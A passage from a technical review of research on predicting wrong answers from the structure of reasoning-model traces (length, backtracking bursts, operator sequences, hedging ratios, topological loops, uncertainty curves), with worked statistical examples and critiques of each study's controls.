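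Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, might also explain part of the correlation. For every model except Claude, Feng and colleagues mixed traces generated at four temperatures, from 0.3 to 1.0. If a higher temperature led to both more abandoned attempts and more wrong answers, the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Temperature can't explain all of the correlation, because it also appeared in Claude's traces, which were all generated at 1.0. But mixing temperatures could make the correlation look stronger than it would be for a user who always runs a model at the same temperature.

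### How strong is the correlation?

With thousands of traces, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. Feng and colleagues report the significance of each correlation but show its strength only as a shade of color. If 3,000 of a model's 4,800 HARP traces came from questions with both right and wrong answers, a correlation of 0.06 would give p = 0.001.

To see what a correlation of a given size would mean for a monitor, suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common and that the feature has a normal distribution with the same spread in each group. A correlation of size r then corresponds to

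AUROC = Φ( √2 · r / √(1 − r²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Size of correlation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 |

A monitor could therefore be barely better than guessing even if its correlation is highly significant. For comparison, Mallappa's within-problem AUROC of 0.715 for length on MATH-500 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37.

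When Feng and colleagues chose the attempt with the lowest failed-step fraction out of 64, accuracy on AIME 2025 was roughly 5 to 13 percentage points higher than with a random choice. A weak signal could produce a gain this large, because picking the most extreme of 64 attempts magnifies its effect. Under the assumptions above, a correlation of only 0.1 would raise accuracy by about 12 points on a problem that the model solves half the time. A user with a single trace gets much less from the same signal, because that trace's failed-step fraction will usually be close to average.

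### Is an abandoned attempt a structural feature?

Feng and colleagues label a step "failed" if it belongs to an abandoned branch, whether or not the step is incorrect. Under this definition, the failed-step fraction is a structural feature, even though a language model has to assign the labels. A trace that correctly rules out three wrong ideas can have a high failed-step fraction.

The definition also treats all abandoned attempts alike, whether the model dropped a dead end or an idea that would have worked. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these cases on logic-grid puzzles, the Game of 24 and planning problems, where a program can determine whether a partial solution could still succeed. They analyzed 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B. A language model converted each step into a standard operation, and a program built a tree from these operations and checked each branch.

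Transition words did not reliably distinguish premature changes of direction from sensible ones. When Li and colleagues treated words such as "alternatively" as signs that the model had given up too soon, half of the flagged steps left branches that could no longer lead to a correct solution. A monitor that counts these words would penalize sensible changes as often as premature ones.

Li and colleagues then compared attempts at the same problem while controlling for length. They report odds ratios, where 1 means no relation and a ratio above 1 means traces with a given feature were more often wrong.

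| Feature of the trace | Odds ratio for a wrong answer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Abandons a branch that could still succeed | 0.83 | 0.69 to 1.02 |
| Derives a result that its earlier results don't permit | 4.57 | 3.22 to 7.03 |

Giving up on a promising branch had no clear relation to wrong answers, because the model usually found the answer another way. It mainly used extra tokens. The model spent a median of 20.8% of the trace on other work before it returned to the branch or the trace ended. Unsupported deductions were much more closely related to errors, but a structural monitor can't find them because it doesn't check whether the steps are valid.

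This result doesn't contradict Feng and colleagues. The failed-step fraction reflects how much of the trace dead ends take up, while Li and colleagues recorded only whether a trace ever abandoned a promising branch. Their labels are also unreliable, since human reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps flagged as abandoning a promising line of reasoning too soon. Mistakes in the labels could have hidden a real relation between abandoned branches and wrong answers.

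If the result is right, though, the failed-step fraction probably predicts errors because of dead ends rather than because models give up too early. Dead ends also use up the token limit. On logic-grid puzzles that Qwen3-8B finished only sometimes, the median cut-off trace had 5,065 tokens in steps that could no longer lead to a correct solution, compared with 2,588 in the median finished trace. As with length, a monitor based on abandoned attempts could therefore look better than it is if the test counts cut-off traces as wrong answers.

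## Do the order and timing of steps matter?

Right and wrong traces differ in the order and timing of their steps, but it is less clear that these differences improve predictions much beyond what length and simple counts achieve. The failed-step fraction ignores timing, so it is the same whether a model abandons an attempt early in the trace or just before it answers. Several newer features include some information about the order of steps.

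### Bursts of backtracking

*The Shape of Overthinking* examined when models backtrack (return to revise or abandon earlier reasoning). Its main data were 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, which attempted each of 60 AIME problems 100 times. The same model, with reasoning switched off, scored each line of a trace from 0 to 100 for how confident it was that the line was a backtrack. The study treats this score as a measure of the backtrack's severity. Low scores mostly went to routine checks, and high scores to lines where the model found a contradiction or dropped its approach.

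A segment counts as a backtrack if its score reaches a chosen threshold. Two successive backtracks belong to the same burst if they start at most 500 words apart. Suppose a trace has backtracks at words 1,000, 1,400, 1,800 and 5,000. The first three form one burst and the fourth stands alone, so three-quarters of the backtracks are in a burst of two or more.

In one trace, Qwen3-8B reached a contradiction in a number theory problem and backtracked four times in a row, at one point writing "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps." It eventually answered 134, but the correct answer was 110.

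The table compares right and wrong traces on the 2024 problems. The ranges cover thresholds of 20, 30 and 40.

| | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one backtrack | 93–96% | over 99% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | about 2,000 words | about 3,000 words |
| Chance that a segment in the last 5% of the trace is a backtrack | 4–5% | 21–25% |
| Bursts of two or more per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 |
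| Share of backtracks inside such bursts | 70–73% | 92–93% |

Almost every trace contains a backtrack, so a monitor that flagged any backtrack would flag nearly every trace. A model can backtrack once early on and still answer correctly. Traces that lead to wrong answers differ in that the model is still backtracking near the end and its backtracks come close together.

Wrong traces averaged more bursts than correct ones in all 12 combinations of three models and four question sets, so the difference was not specific to Qwen3-8B or AIME. This held whether the maximum gap was 250, 500 or 1,000 words. The difference was small on GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3-8B averaged 0.77 bursts in correct traces and 1.05 in wrong ones.

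Much of the difference in the number of bursts comes from trace length. On the 2024 problems, the median wrong trace had 14,898 words and the median correct one had 5,752. Dividing each group's average number of bursts by its median length gives about 0.3 bursts per 1,000 words for both.

Late backtracking is harder to attribute to length, because the comparison uses the same relative position in each trace. But the averages pool all the problems, so harder problems could produce both more late backtracking and more wrong answers. Token limits could also contribute, because a cut-off trace stops mid-argument, where backtracking is more likely than at the end of a finished trace, when the model is usually settling on an answer.

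### Do bursts predict errors better than a count?

*The Shape of Overthinking* mainly studies bursts as a signal for stopping a trace early, but it also uses them to filter finished traces. It fits a logistic regression on three burst features and always tests it on a problem left out of the fitting. A second regression uses only the number of backtracks.

| Rule for keeping a trace | Accuracy, 2024 | Accuracy, 2025 | Traces discarded (2024, 2025) |
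|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 73.2% | 64.5% | none |
| Burst features | 77.8% | 68.0% | 47%, 56% |
| Number of backtracks | 79.2% | 69.4% | 44%, 53% |
| At most 12,000 words | 80.6% | 71.7% | 30%, 39% |

The plain count did slightly better than the burst features, and the length limit did better than both while discarding fewer traces. Bursts are associated with errors, but this test gives no reason to prefer them to length when the whole trace is available.

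The burst filter beat a stricter limit of 8,000 words, which lowered accuracy in both years. This result probably depends on how problems with no remaining traces are scored. A limit of 2,000 words, which discards 99.8% of traces, gave accuracies of 10.0% and 6.7%, or exactly 3 and 2 problems out of 30. This suggests a problem with no traces left counts as zero. The low accuracy under strict limits would then come from hard problems that have no short traces, not from errors in the short traces.

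Burst features may still add a little information. Adding them to simpler counts improved the fit of the regression at several points in the trace, with p-values as low as 7 × 10⁻⁹. But a standard test of this kind treats all the traces as independent. These traces aren't, because they come from 100 attempts at each of only 60 problems, so p-values from such a test would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

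### Does it matter when the first mistake comes?

Feng and colleagues compared attempts at the same question and found that the depth of the first failed step in their graphs had little relation to correctness. In the burst study, the first backtrack came about 1,000 words earlier in correct traces. The two studies measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A failed step belongs to an attempt that the model abandons, while a backtrack may only correct a calculation within the same approach.

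The difference of 1,000 words may also come from trace length. As a share of the trace, the first backtrack on the 2024 problems came earlier in wrong traces, about a fifth of the way through a typical one (3,000 of 14,898 words), compared with about a third for a typical correct trace (2,000 of 5,752). Since the direction of the difference depends on whether position is measured in words or as a share of the trace, the position of the first backtrack is a poor warning sign, which fits Feng and colleagues' result.

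The more important finding about bursts concerns what happens after the first backtrack. That can't be inferred from the depth of the first failed step, so Feng and colleagues' result is not evidence against late bursts. A proper test of late bursts would have to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The AIME data would suit this well because it has 100 attempts per problem.

### Sequences of operators

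*ReasonOps* keeps the order of every step in a trace, and it finds the kinds of step without anyone defining them in advance. It uses only the way sentences begin:

1. A program collects the first three words of every sentence in 44,662 traces, from 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks.
2. It keeps an opening that appears in at least 100 traces and three benchmarks, if all three words are among the 2,000 most common. This removes openings tied to one subject, such as "the double bond" in chemistry.
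3. A small language model converts each of the 5,464 remaining openings into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into seven groups, called operators.
4. A sentence with one of these openings starts a new span, which takes the label of its group. Any other sentence joins the span before it.

The seven operators are initiating ("let me check"), grounding ("looking at"), constraining ("now we need"), inferring ("so the answer"), hypothesizing ("alternatively perhaps"), qualifying ("but the problem") and backtracking ("wait no"). The researchers used language models to name the groups and choose how many to use. Labeling a new trace requires only a dictionary and takes less than a millisecond, so it uses far less compute than building a thought-tree.

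The labels are rough. In one example, "Therefore, the possible integer roots are the factors of −14" counts as hypothesizing. Backtracking also rarely means that the model abandoned its approach. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 1,294 backtracking passages from GPQA traces, 85.4% as only rechecking a single calculation or fact and 1.6% as changing the overall strategy.

The researchers trained a small transformer, a neural network that processes sequences, to score correct attempts above wrong ones at the same problem. Its input for each span was the operator, the pair it formed with the previous operator, and the span's relative position in the trace. They tested the transformer on new problems, and the table shows the within-problem AUROC.

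| Benchmark | Operator sequence | Length | Share of backtracking | Count of "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.801 | 0.500 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.727 | 0.426 | 0.616 | 0.591 |
| GPQA | 0.691 | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.602 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.645 | 0.559 | 0.520 | 0.501 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.635 | 0.587 | 0.628 | 0.633 |
| MATH | 0.612 | 0.407 | 0.464 | 0.483 |
| All six | 0.701 | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.600 |

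These are among the best within-problem results for a structural monitor, but they don't show how much the order of the steps contributed. Each baseline used a single feature, so none tested the shares of all seven operators together. A second classifier, which used those shares along with transition rates and the opening phrases, also scored 0.701. Shuffling the operators within each trace and retraining the transformer would show how much its score depends on their order.

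More seriously, the attempts at each problem came from 12 models, with up to five attempts per model. Operators are a good indicator of which model wrote a trace, so the classifier could rank attempts partly by recognizing the stronger models, as in Shi and Assunção's study of coding runs. That part of the signal wouldn't help a user who always runs the same model. Separate AUROCs for attempts by the same model would show how well the classifier works without it.

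The transformer can also predict wrong answers from unfinished traces. Its AUROC over all six benchmarks was 0.605 after the first tenth of the spans, 0.664 after half and 0.701 at the end. On AIME, it was 0.740 after half. The early figures may partly reflect the transformer identifying which model wrote the trace, since a model's habits of phrasing are visible from the first sentences. A trace's halfway point is also unknown until the trace ends, so a live monitor would have to make its prediction after a fixed number of steps instead.

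### Transition matrices

A simpler way to keep some of the order is to count how often one kind of step follows another. Take the eight-step trace about multiples of 3 and 5. Label step 1 "read", step 4, where the model notices the overlap, "check", and the other six "work". The seven transitions between neighboring steps form this matrix:

| From ↓ / to → | Read | Work | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
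| Read | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Work | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Check | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Dividing each count by seven gives rates, so that long and short traces are comparable. Each cell then becomes one feature.

A transition matrix records which steps are adjacent but not when they occur. If the model made its check at step 3 or step 7 instead of step 4, the matrix would be the same. It therefore can't be used to distinguish an early repair from a late one, which is the main distinction in the burst study.

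Two studies labeled the steps with categories from research on human thinking. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* used six levels from education research: remembering, understanding, applying, analyzing, evaluating and creating. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used the "episodes" that Alan Schoenfeld identified in recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved math problems: reading, analyzing, planning, implementing, exploring, verifying and monitoring. It also added answering. GPT-5 assigned the labels and agreed with human labels on 86% of 7,067 sentences.

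Both studies fitted a regularized logistic regression, with a weight wₖ for each feature xₖ:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b + Σ wₖxₖ

The fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimize

prediction loss + λ Σ |wₖ|

The second term penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero, and λ controls how strong the penalty is. Because the researchers first put all the features on a common scale, the weights within one study are comparable. These were among the largest:

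| Labels | Feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Schoenfeld | Exploring → monitoring | +0.41 |
| Schoenfeld | Exploring → analyzing | +0.31 |
| Schoenfeld | Exploring → answering | −0.41 |
| Schoenfeld | Exploring → verifying | −0.45 |
| Schoenfeld | Share of exploring | −0.54 |
| Bloom | Applying → evaluating | +0.18 |
| Bloom | Remembering → understanding | +0.13 |
| Bloom | Analyzing → evaluating | −0.12 |
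| Bloom | Evaluating → analyzing | −0.13 |
| Bloom | Total tokens | −0.44 |

A weight of +0.41 means that if the feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of e^0.41, or about 1.5. Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that exploration tends to lead to a correct answer when the model then assesses its progress or returns to analysis, and to a wrong one when it goes straight to an answer.

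That account is sensible, but the weights alone don't show that a monitor would work on new traces, and Li, Fan and colleagues report no accuracy on held-out traces. They fitted a model with 75 features to only 500 traces, and 50 of the weights were not zero, so some of them probably reflect chance. The traces also came from five models on 100 problems, so the share of exploring could partly measure how hard a problem is.

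*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* does report held-out results. The full model had an AUROC of 0.676 and an accuracy of 63.1%, compared with 0.613 and 62.3% for length alone. Labeling every step with a 70-billion-parameter model therefore improved the ranking of answers somewhat, but hardly changed the number of correct predictions at a fixed threshold.

Recognizing which model wrote a trace can't explain this gain, because the researchers kept equal numbers of right and wrong traces for each model and dataset. But the full classifier also used the shares of the six kinds of thinking, so the transitions may account for only part of the improvement. The researchers don't state whether they kept all attempts at a problem in the same fold. If they didn't, the classifier may have trained on other models' attempts at the test problems.

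The two sets of weights also differ for checks made right after a calculation. With Bloom's labels, the transition from applying a method to evaluating the result had the largest positive weight. With Schoenfeld's labels, the nearest equivalent, from implementing to verifying, had a weight of zero. Both results could be right, since the labels and problems differ, but a monitor designer can't yet assume that such a check is a good sign.

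An experiment that changed the order of steps provides better evidence that order matters. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, labeled 28 elements of reasoning in 192,000 traces from 18 models. The models most often began building a solution right away, but in successful traces they first identified the relevant features and constraints of the problem. When the researchers instructed models to follow the order found in successful traces, the strongest models' accuracy on ill-structured problems rose by 9.7 percentage points. Weaker models became less accurate. The instructions also suggested what to think about, so the order may not explain all of the improvement.

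### Hedging and checking

Some monitors use particular words as signs of structure. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, count hedges such as "maybe" and checking phrases such as "let me check". If a trace has h hedges and v checking phrases, its hedge-to-verify ratio is

HVR = h / (v + 1)

A trace with six hedges and two checking phrases scores 2, and one with six hedges and no checking phrases scores 6. The idea is that doubt is less worrying if the model acts on it. But the ratio ignores order, so a trace that checks its work and then starts to doubt scores the same as one with the same counts that doubts and then checks.

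The researchers made a separate word list for each model they tested. They asked several language models for words that express doubt or checking, then searched 90 of the tested model's traces for common phrases with similar meanings. Making the lists requires no answer key. They tested the ratio on seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, and averaged the AUROC over the 21 combinations.

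| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.696 |
| Semantic entropy (10 samples) | 0.741 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.751 |
| Length and stated confidence | 0.775 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio and stated confidence | 0.790 |

The ratio did better than length when each was used alone, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers combined each with stated confidence. For three of the seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers had only summaries of the traces. The ratio still scored 0.729 on these summaries, which makes it one of the few structural features that work when a company hides the full trace.

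Of 1,384 traces with no hedges, 96.1% led to a correct answer, compared with about 80.5% of all traces. The absence of hedging is therefore a good reason to accept an answer. Hedging is a poor reason to flag one, because flagging every trace with a hedge would catch about 95% of the wrong answers but also about 70% of the correct ones, and only a quarter of the flagged answers would be wrong.

How often the rule applies depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries had no hedges 53% of the time, compared with 4% for Qwen3 4B's traces. Pandey and colleagues also give a corrected accuracy of 99.4%, after finding that most of the 54 apparent errors came from faulty answer keys, formatting or ambiguous questions. They describe reviewing only the apparent errors. Some answers marked correct may also have been wrong, so the corrected figure is probably too high.

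Because each model answered each question once, these results can't show whether hedging says anything about the attempt or only about the question. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested this directly. They had GPT-4o label nine behaviors in 15,282 traces from 15 small open models, about half of them reasoning models. They then computed each behavior's "lift":

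lift = P(correct | behavior present) − P(correct | behavior absent)

The reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty three to seven times as often as comparable models without reasoning training. Across all the language models' traces, those that expressed doubt were more often wrong, with a lift of −13.9 percentage points. But when Qwen3-4B's reasoning version attempted each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times, the average lift within a problem was +0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In this model, expressions of doubt seem to show mainly that the problem is hard.

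This fits Althoubi's finding that a count of hedging words predicted nothing once length was known. A hedge-to-verify ratio could still be useful, because Nyandwi and colleagues recorded only whether a trace expressed doubt, not how often it did or whether the model checked its work afterward.

Other behaviors were strongly associated with correct answers even among traces for the same problem. Traces in which the model corrected itself were right 26.7 percentage points more often, and traces whose confidence matched the strength of their reasoning were right 30.5 points more often. These figures are less trustworthy because GPT-4o, which judged the traces, was given the correct answers. When a trace's answer was wrong, this may have made GPT-4o less likely to label its confidence as justified or a revision as a correction. Matching confidence to the strength of the reasoning also isn't a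 structural feature, since judging it requires assessing whether the reasoning is sound.

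## Does the geometric shape of a trace say anything more?

There is little evidence so far that the geometric shape of a trace predicts wrong answers better than its length does. Researchers disagree about whether loops in the shape are a good sign or a bad one. Only one of the four studies discussed here reports an AUROC for predicting correct answers. Curves of the model's uncertainty over time have a somewhat better record, but they require token probabilities as well as the text.

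### From steps to loops

Researchers give a trace a shape by using an embedding model to convert each step into a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. Steps with similar meanings become nearby points. Persistent homology then describes the cloud of points at every scale. It gradually raises a distance threshold from zero, joining two points once the threshold reaches the distance between them. Whenever three points are all joined to each other, it fills in the triangle between them. A loop is a ring of joined points around a gap that no triangles fill.

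Suppose a trace has four steps, and their points lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1.

| Threshold | Clusters | Loops | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 4 | 0 | No two points are close enough to join |
| 1 to 1.41 | 1 | 1 | The four sides join the points into a ring |
| 1.41 and above | 1 | 0 | The diagonals join opposite corners, and triangles fill the ring |

The loop is born at 1 and dies at √2 (about 1.41), so its lifetime, or persistence, is about 0.41. Loops with very short lifetimes are often noise.

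If the model writes a fifth step whose point lies at the center of the square, the loop never appears. The center is 0.71 from each corner, so when the sides join at 1, triangles through the center fill the square. One extra sentence can therefore remove a loop, and so can a different rule for splitting the trace into steps. The order of the steps doesn't affect the loop unless the researcher adds information about order to the coordinates.

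### Similarity to human solutions

In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2026) computed 28 features of this kind for eight open reasoning models, using one trace per model for each of 180 AIME problems. They compared these features with six graph measures adapted from Minegishi and colleagues, such as the number of times a trace returns to the same cluster of steps.

Their target was the quality of the trace, not the correctness of the answer, and they measured quality as similarity to solutions written by people. An algorithm normally used to align genetic or protein sequences matched the steps of each trace to the steps of a human solution, and the score was the average similarity of the matched steps. A trace that followed the usual method could therefore score well even if it made a mistake in the last line.

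Averaged over the eight models, the topological features explained 23.6% of the variation in this score, and the graph measures explained 6.4%. Much of the 23.6% comes from the number of features. Of the 28 topological features, 25 were independent, and 25 features with no relation to the score would still explain about 25/179, or 14%, of the variation among 180 traces. After the standard adjustment for the number of features, the averages are 11.2% and 3.2%, and the topological features still explained more than the graph measures for seven of the eight models.

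The graph measures were also at a disadvantage. Tan and colleagues sorted the steps of each trace into 200 clusters, or into one cluster per step if the trace had fewer than 200 steps. The graph of a shorter trace is therefore a plain chain, with no cycles unless the model repeats a step exactly.

The number of loops correlated so closely with the number of steps that Tan and colleagues put both in the same group of features. In a regression on all the traces, this group had no clear relation to the score. Some other features were related to it, and they conclude that better traces keep to a main line, with short, varied checks and no large detours late in the trace. But the regression explained only about 7% of the variation in the score. They also warn that a loop among the points need not correspond to a detour in the argument.

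### Are loops a good sign?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Global Hypothesis Space for Enhancing Synergistic Reasoning Chain* that correct answers came with more persistent loops. Persistence alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74 over eight benchmarks, and between 0.70 and 0.78 on each one. The overall figure is 0.671 in another table, with no explanation for the difference, and a third table lists 0.726 for DeepSeek-V3 alone.

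These loops come from a graph of several attempts at each problem, not from a single trace. Zhang and colleagues sampled the attempts mostly from general-purpose models such as GPT-4o-mini and merged steps with the same meaning. The distance between two steps depended on their meaning and position, the model's confidence in them, and whether a language model judged that one supported or refuted the other. A loop can therefore form when two attempts reach the same result by different routes. This is a kind of agreement, so it is not surprising that loops predict correct answers. But because one graph covers all the attempts at a problem, its overall persistence can't show which attempt is right.

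Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found mixed results in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*. They prompted GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which have no reasoning training, in three ways. The first produces a single line of reasoning, the second explores several branches, and the third can also merge them. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on MATH.

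| Method | Accuracy | Average number of loops |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | 47.5% | 0.12 |
| Branches | 61.7% | 0.25 |
| Branches that can merge | 65.7% | 0.56 |

More loops went with higher accuracy here, but the methods with more loops also explore more. The pattern didn't hold for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, where the single line had the fewest loops and the highest accuracy. Part of the difference in loops also comes from the coordinates, because Li and colleagues added information about each step's position to them, using a different formula for each method.

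Within each method, accuracy rose with the number of loops in everything the model had explored, but fell with the number of loops in the final path to the answer. Token count showed the same reversal, and over the full exploration it and running time both predicted accuracy better than loops did. The reversal may therefore have more to do with length than with loops. Exploring widely helps these models, but a longer final path goes with lower accuracy, as a longer trace does in most of the studies of trace length.

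Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, built shapes from words instead of embeddings. Each word is a point, and each sentence joins all the words in it and fills the space between them. Suppose the first sentence of a proof uses "odd" and "square", the second "square" and "remainder", and the third "odd" and "remainder". The three words form a ring with a hole, because each pair has shared a sentence but no sentence has contained all three. If the fourth sentence uses all three, it fills the hole. The lifetime of a hole is the number of sentences it stays open, so it depends on the order of the sentences.

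They hypothesize that good reasoning brings together ideas it has already used in pairs, and so leaves fewer holes open. They tested this on traces from 48 open models on 30 problems from AIME 2026. Each trace's score was the total lifetime of its holes divided by the average total for 200 shuffled versions of the same text. More capable models tended to have lower scores, with a rank correlation of −0.444 between the score and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

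That result compares models, not right and wrong answers, and writing style could explain part of it. In another test, Kapulkin and Kershaw paired papers written by OpenAI's models with human papers from the same fields of mathematics. The human paper had the simpler shape in 126 of 135 pairs. The AI papers came from a collection of solutions to open problems, so a complex shape doesn't imply wrong mathematics.

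The four studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the sign:

| Study | What forms the shape | What it is compared with | Sign for loops | Control for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Steps of one trace | Similarity to human solutions | Mixed | Partial |
| Zhang and colleagues | Merged steps of several attempts | Correct answers | Positive | None reported |
| Li and colleagues | Steps from three prompting methods | Correct answers | Positive for all exploration, negative for the final path | None reported |
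| Kapulkin and Kershaw | Words that share sentences | Capability of the model | Negative | Same number of sentences, shuffled baseline |

The results can all be true, because a loop means something different in each study. A loop can form when a trace reaches the same result by two routes, which is reassuring, or when the model never brings three ideas together, which may mean it left the reasoning unfinished. This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has applied the different constructions to the same traces.

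Kapulkin and Kershaw controlled for length most carefully, by using only the first 100 sentences of each trace and discarding shorter traces. A monitor that used this method would leave out the end of a long trace, where the study of backtracking bursts found one of the clearest differences between right and wrong answers.

None of the four studies compared right and wrong attempts by one reasoning model at the same problem while holding length constant. Until someone does, a designer can't know whether a loop should raise or lower the estimated chance of an error. The AUROC of 0.74 is lower than any that Althoubi got from length alone on MATH-500, although the models and problems differed.

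### Curves of uncertainty

Another way to give a trace a shape is to plot how uncertain the model is at each token. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, used three measures of uncertainty:

- the entropy of the distribution over the next token
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token that the model chose
- how strongly that probability would respond to small changes in the model's weights, measured as the squared length of its gradient

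They computed each measure for the next token and again for the model's eventual answer, which gave six curves per trace. They then reduced each curve to five numbers: its averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of the best-fitting straight line, and r², which measures how closely the curve follows that line.

Suppose the entropy at four evenly spaced points is 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The slope is −0.20 per point, and r² is 1 because the points lie exactly on a line. If the values are instead 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the slope is −0.22 per point, and r² falls to 0.83 because the entropy drops quickly at first and then more slowly.

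A logistic regression on the resulting 30 features predicted whether the answer was correct. The table shows its AUROC on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems. The comparison signal, Self-Certainty, measures how far each token's distribution is from uniform and doesn't use the shape of the curve.

| Model | Curves, GSM8K | Self-Certainty, GSM8K | Curves, ProntoQA | Self-Certainty, ProntoQA |
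|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The best score, 0.807, comes from a very small model without full reasoning training, and the same model's score on ProntoQA was close to chance. Only the last two rows cover reasoning models. For Qwen3 on GSM8K, the 30 features did no better than Self-Certainty.

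The scores also don't show how much the shape of the curves contributes, because the 30 features include average levels of uncertainty, which were mostly higher in wrong traces. Uncertainty usually fell less over a wrong trace, so the slope may well help. Linearity is less dependable, because correct traces followed a straight line more closely than wrong ones for Llama 3.1 but less closely for the reasoning models.

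Grünefeld and colleagues report no comparison with length. The slope depends directly on trace length unless a researcher rescales traces to a common length. If entropy falls by 0.5, the slope is −0.001 per token over 500 tokens but −0.00025 over 2,000. They also used only one attempt per question, so question difficulty could explain much of the AUROC.

Their most useful-looking result is an AUROC of up to 0.801 after 300 tokens on GSM8K. The same caution applies here, because the early-warning probe that Bulut tested did no better than chance within problems. Judging by Su and colleagues' averages, 300 tokens can also be nearly half of a small reasoning model's correct GSM8K trace.

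Computing the gradients requires access to the model's weights, and computing the curves for the eventual answer requires an extra pass through the model at every step. Most of that work may be unnecessary. On GSM8K, five features of the next-token entropy curve alone scored 0.788 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.723 for Qwen3, close to the scores with all 30 features. But for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the five features scored 0.703, compared with 0.786 for all 30.

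### How length can reverse a result

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* shows how misleading geometry can be without a correction for length. The study recorded a model's activations every ten tokens, which gives a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. It then measured how direct the path was:

directness = distance from start to end / total length of the path

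A straight path has a directness of 1. Longer paths tend to be less direct simply because they have more steps. If a path takes n steps of length 1 in random directions, its length is n but it ends about √n from its start, so its directness is about 1/√n. This is 0.10 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 400.

Suppose the path for an easy problem has 100 steps and a directness of 0.10, and the path for a hard problem has 400 steps and a directness of 0.06. The hard problem's path is less direct than the easy one's, but more direct than we would expect for its length.

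Something similar happened with real models. Across six reasoning models, the median correlation between difficulty and directness on competitive programming problems was −0.73. The researchers then fitted directness to the logarithm of the trace's length and removed the part that length explained, which changed the median correlation to +0.41. The same correction also changed the median from negative to positive on logic problems (+0.26) and on MATH (only +0.05).

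The corrected figures depend on how the correction is made. Replacing the logarithm of length with 1/√length barely changed the ranking of the models. The ranking was very different with two other methods, one that also used the logarithm of directness and one that compared traces of similar length. On the programming problems, the gap between reasoning models and comparable models without reasoning training persisted with all four methods, but its size varied.

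A monitor could therefore find that uncorrected directness predicts wrong answers only because directness falls as traces get longer. Corrected directness might add information, but the study related it to difficulty and did not test whether it predicts errors. On the programming problems, the reasoning models' corrected paths were more direct when the problem was harder, and this trend was stronger among correct answers than wrong ones.

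## Does a monitor fitted on easy tasks work on harder ones?

A monitor fitted on easy tasks can keep some ability to separate right from wrong answers on harder ones, but its cutoff often stops working, and some features stop predicting errors at all. This matters because answer keys are easiest to get for easy tasks, while people most need a warning on tasks that are hard to check. In the most direct test, by Fang and colleagues, the monitor's accuracy stayed fairly stable as the tasks got harder. But accuracy also depends on how many answers are wrong, and a rule that ignores the trace would have done at least as well on about half of the harder test sets.

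### Direction, ranking and threshold

Difficulty transfer is how well a monitor fitted on tasks of one difficulty works on tasks of another. A feature's direction transfers if, for example, longer traces are more often wrong on the hard tasks too. The ranking transfers if the monitor's AUROC stays about as high. The threshold transfers if the same cutoff still catches a similar share of wrong answers and flags a similar share of correct ones.

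Suppose trace lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens. On easy tasks, correct traces average 4,000 tokens and wrong ones 7,000, and the monitor flags every trace over 5,500. The table shows three ways hard tasks might differ.

| | Easy tasks | Hard: all traces longer | Hard: smaller gap | Hard: gap reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, correct | 4,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
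| Mean length, wrong | 7,000 | 9,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 77% | 96% | 77% | 77% |
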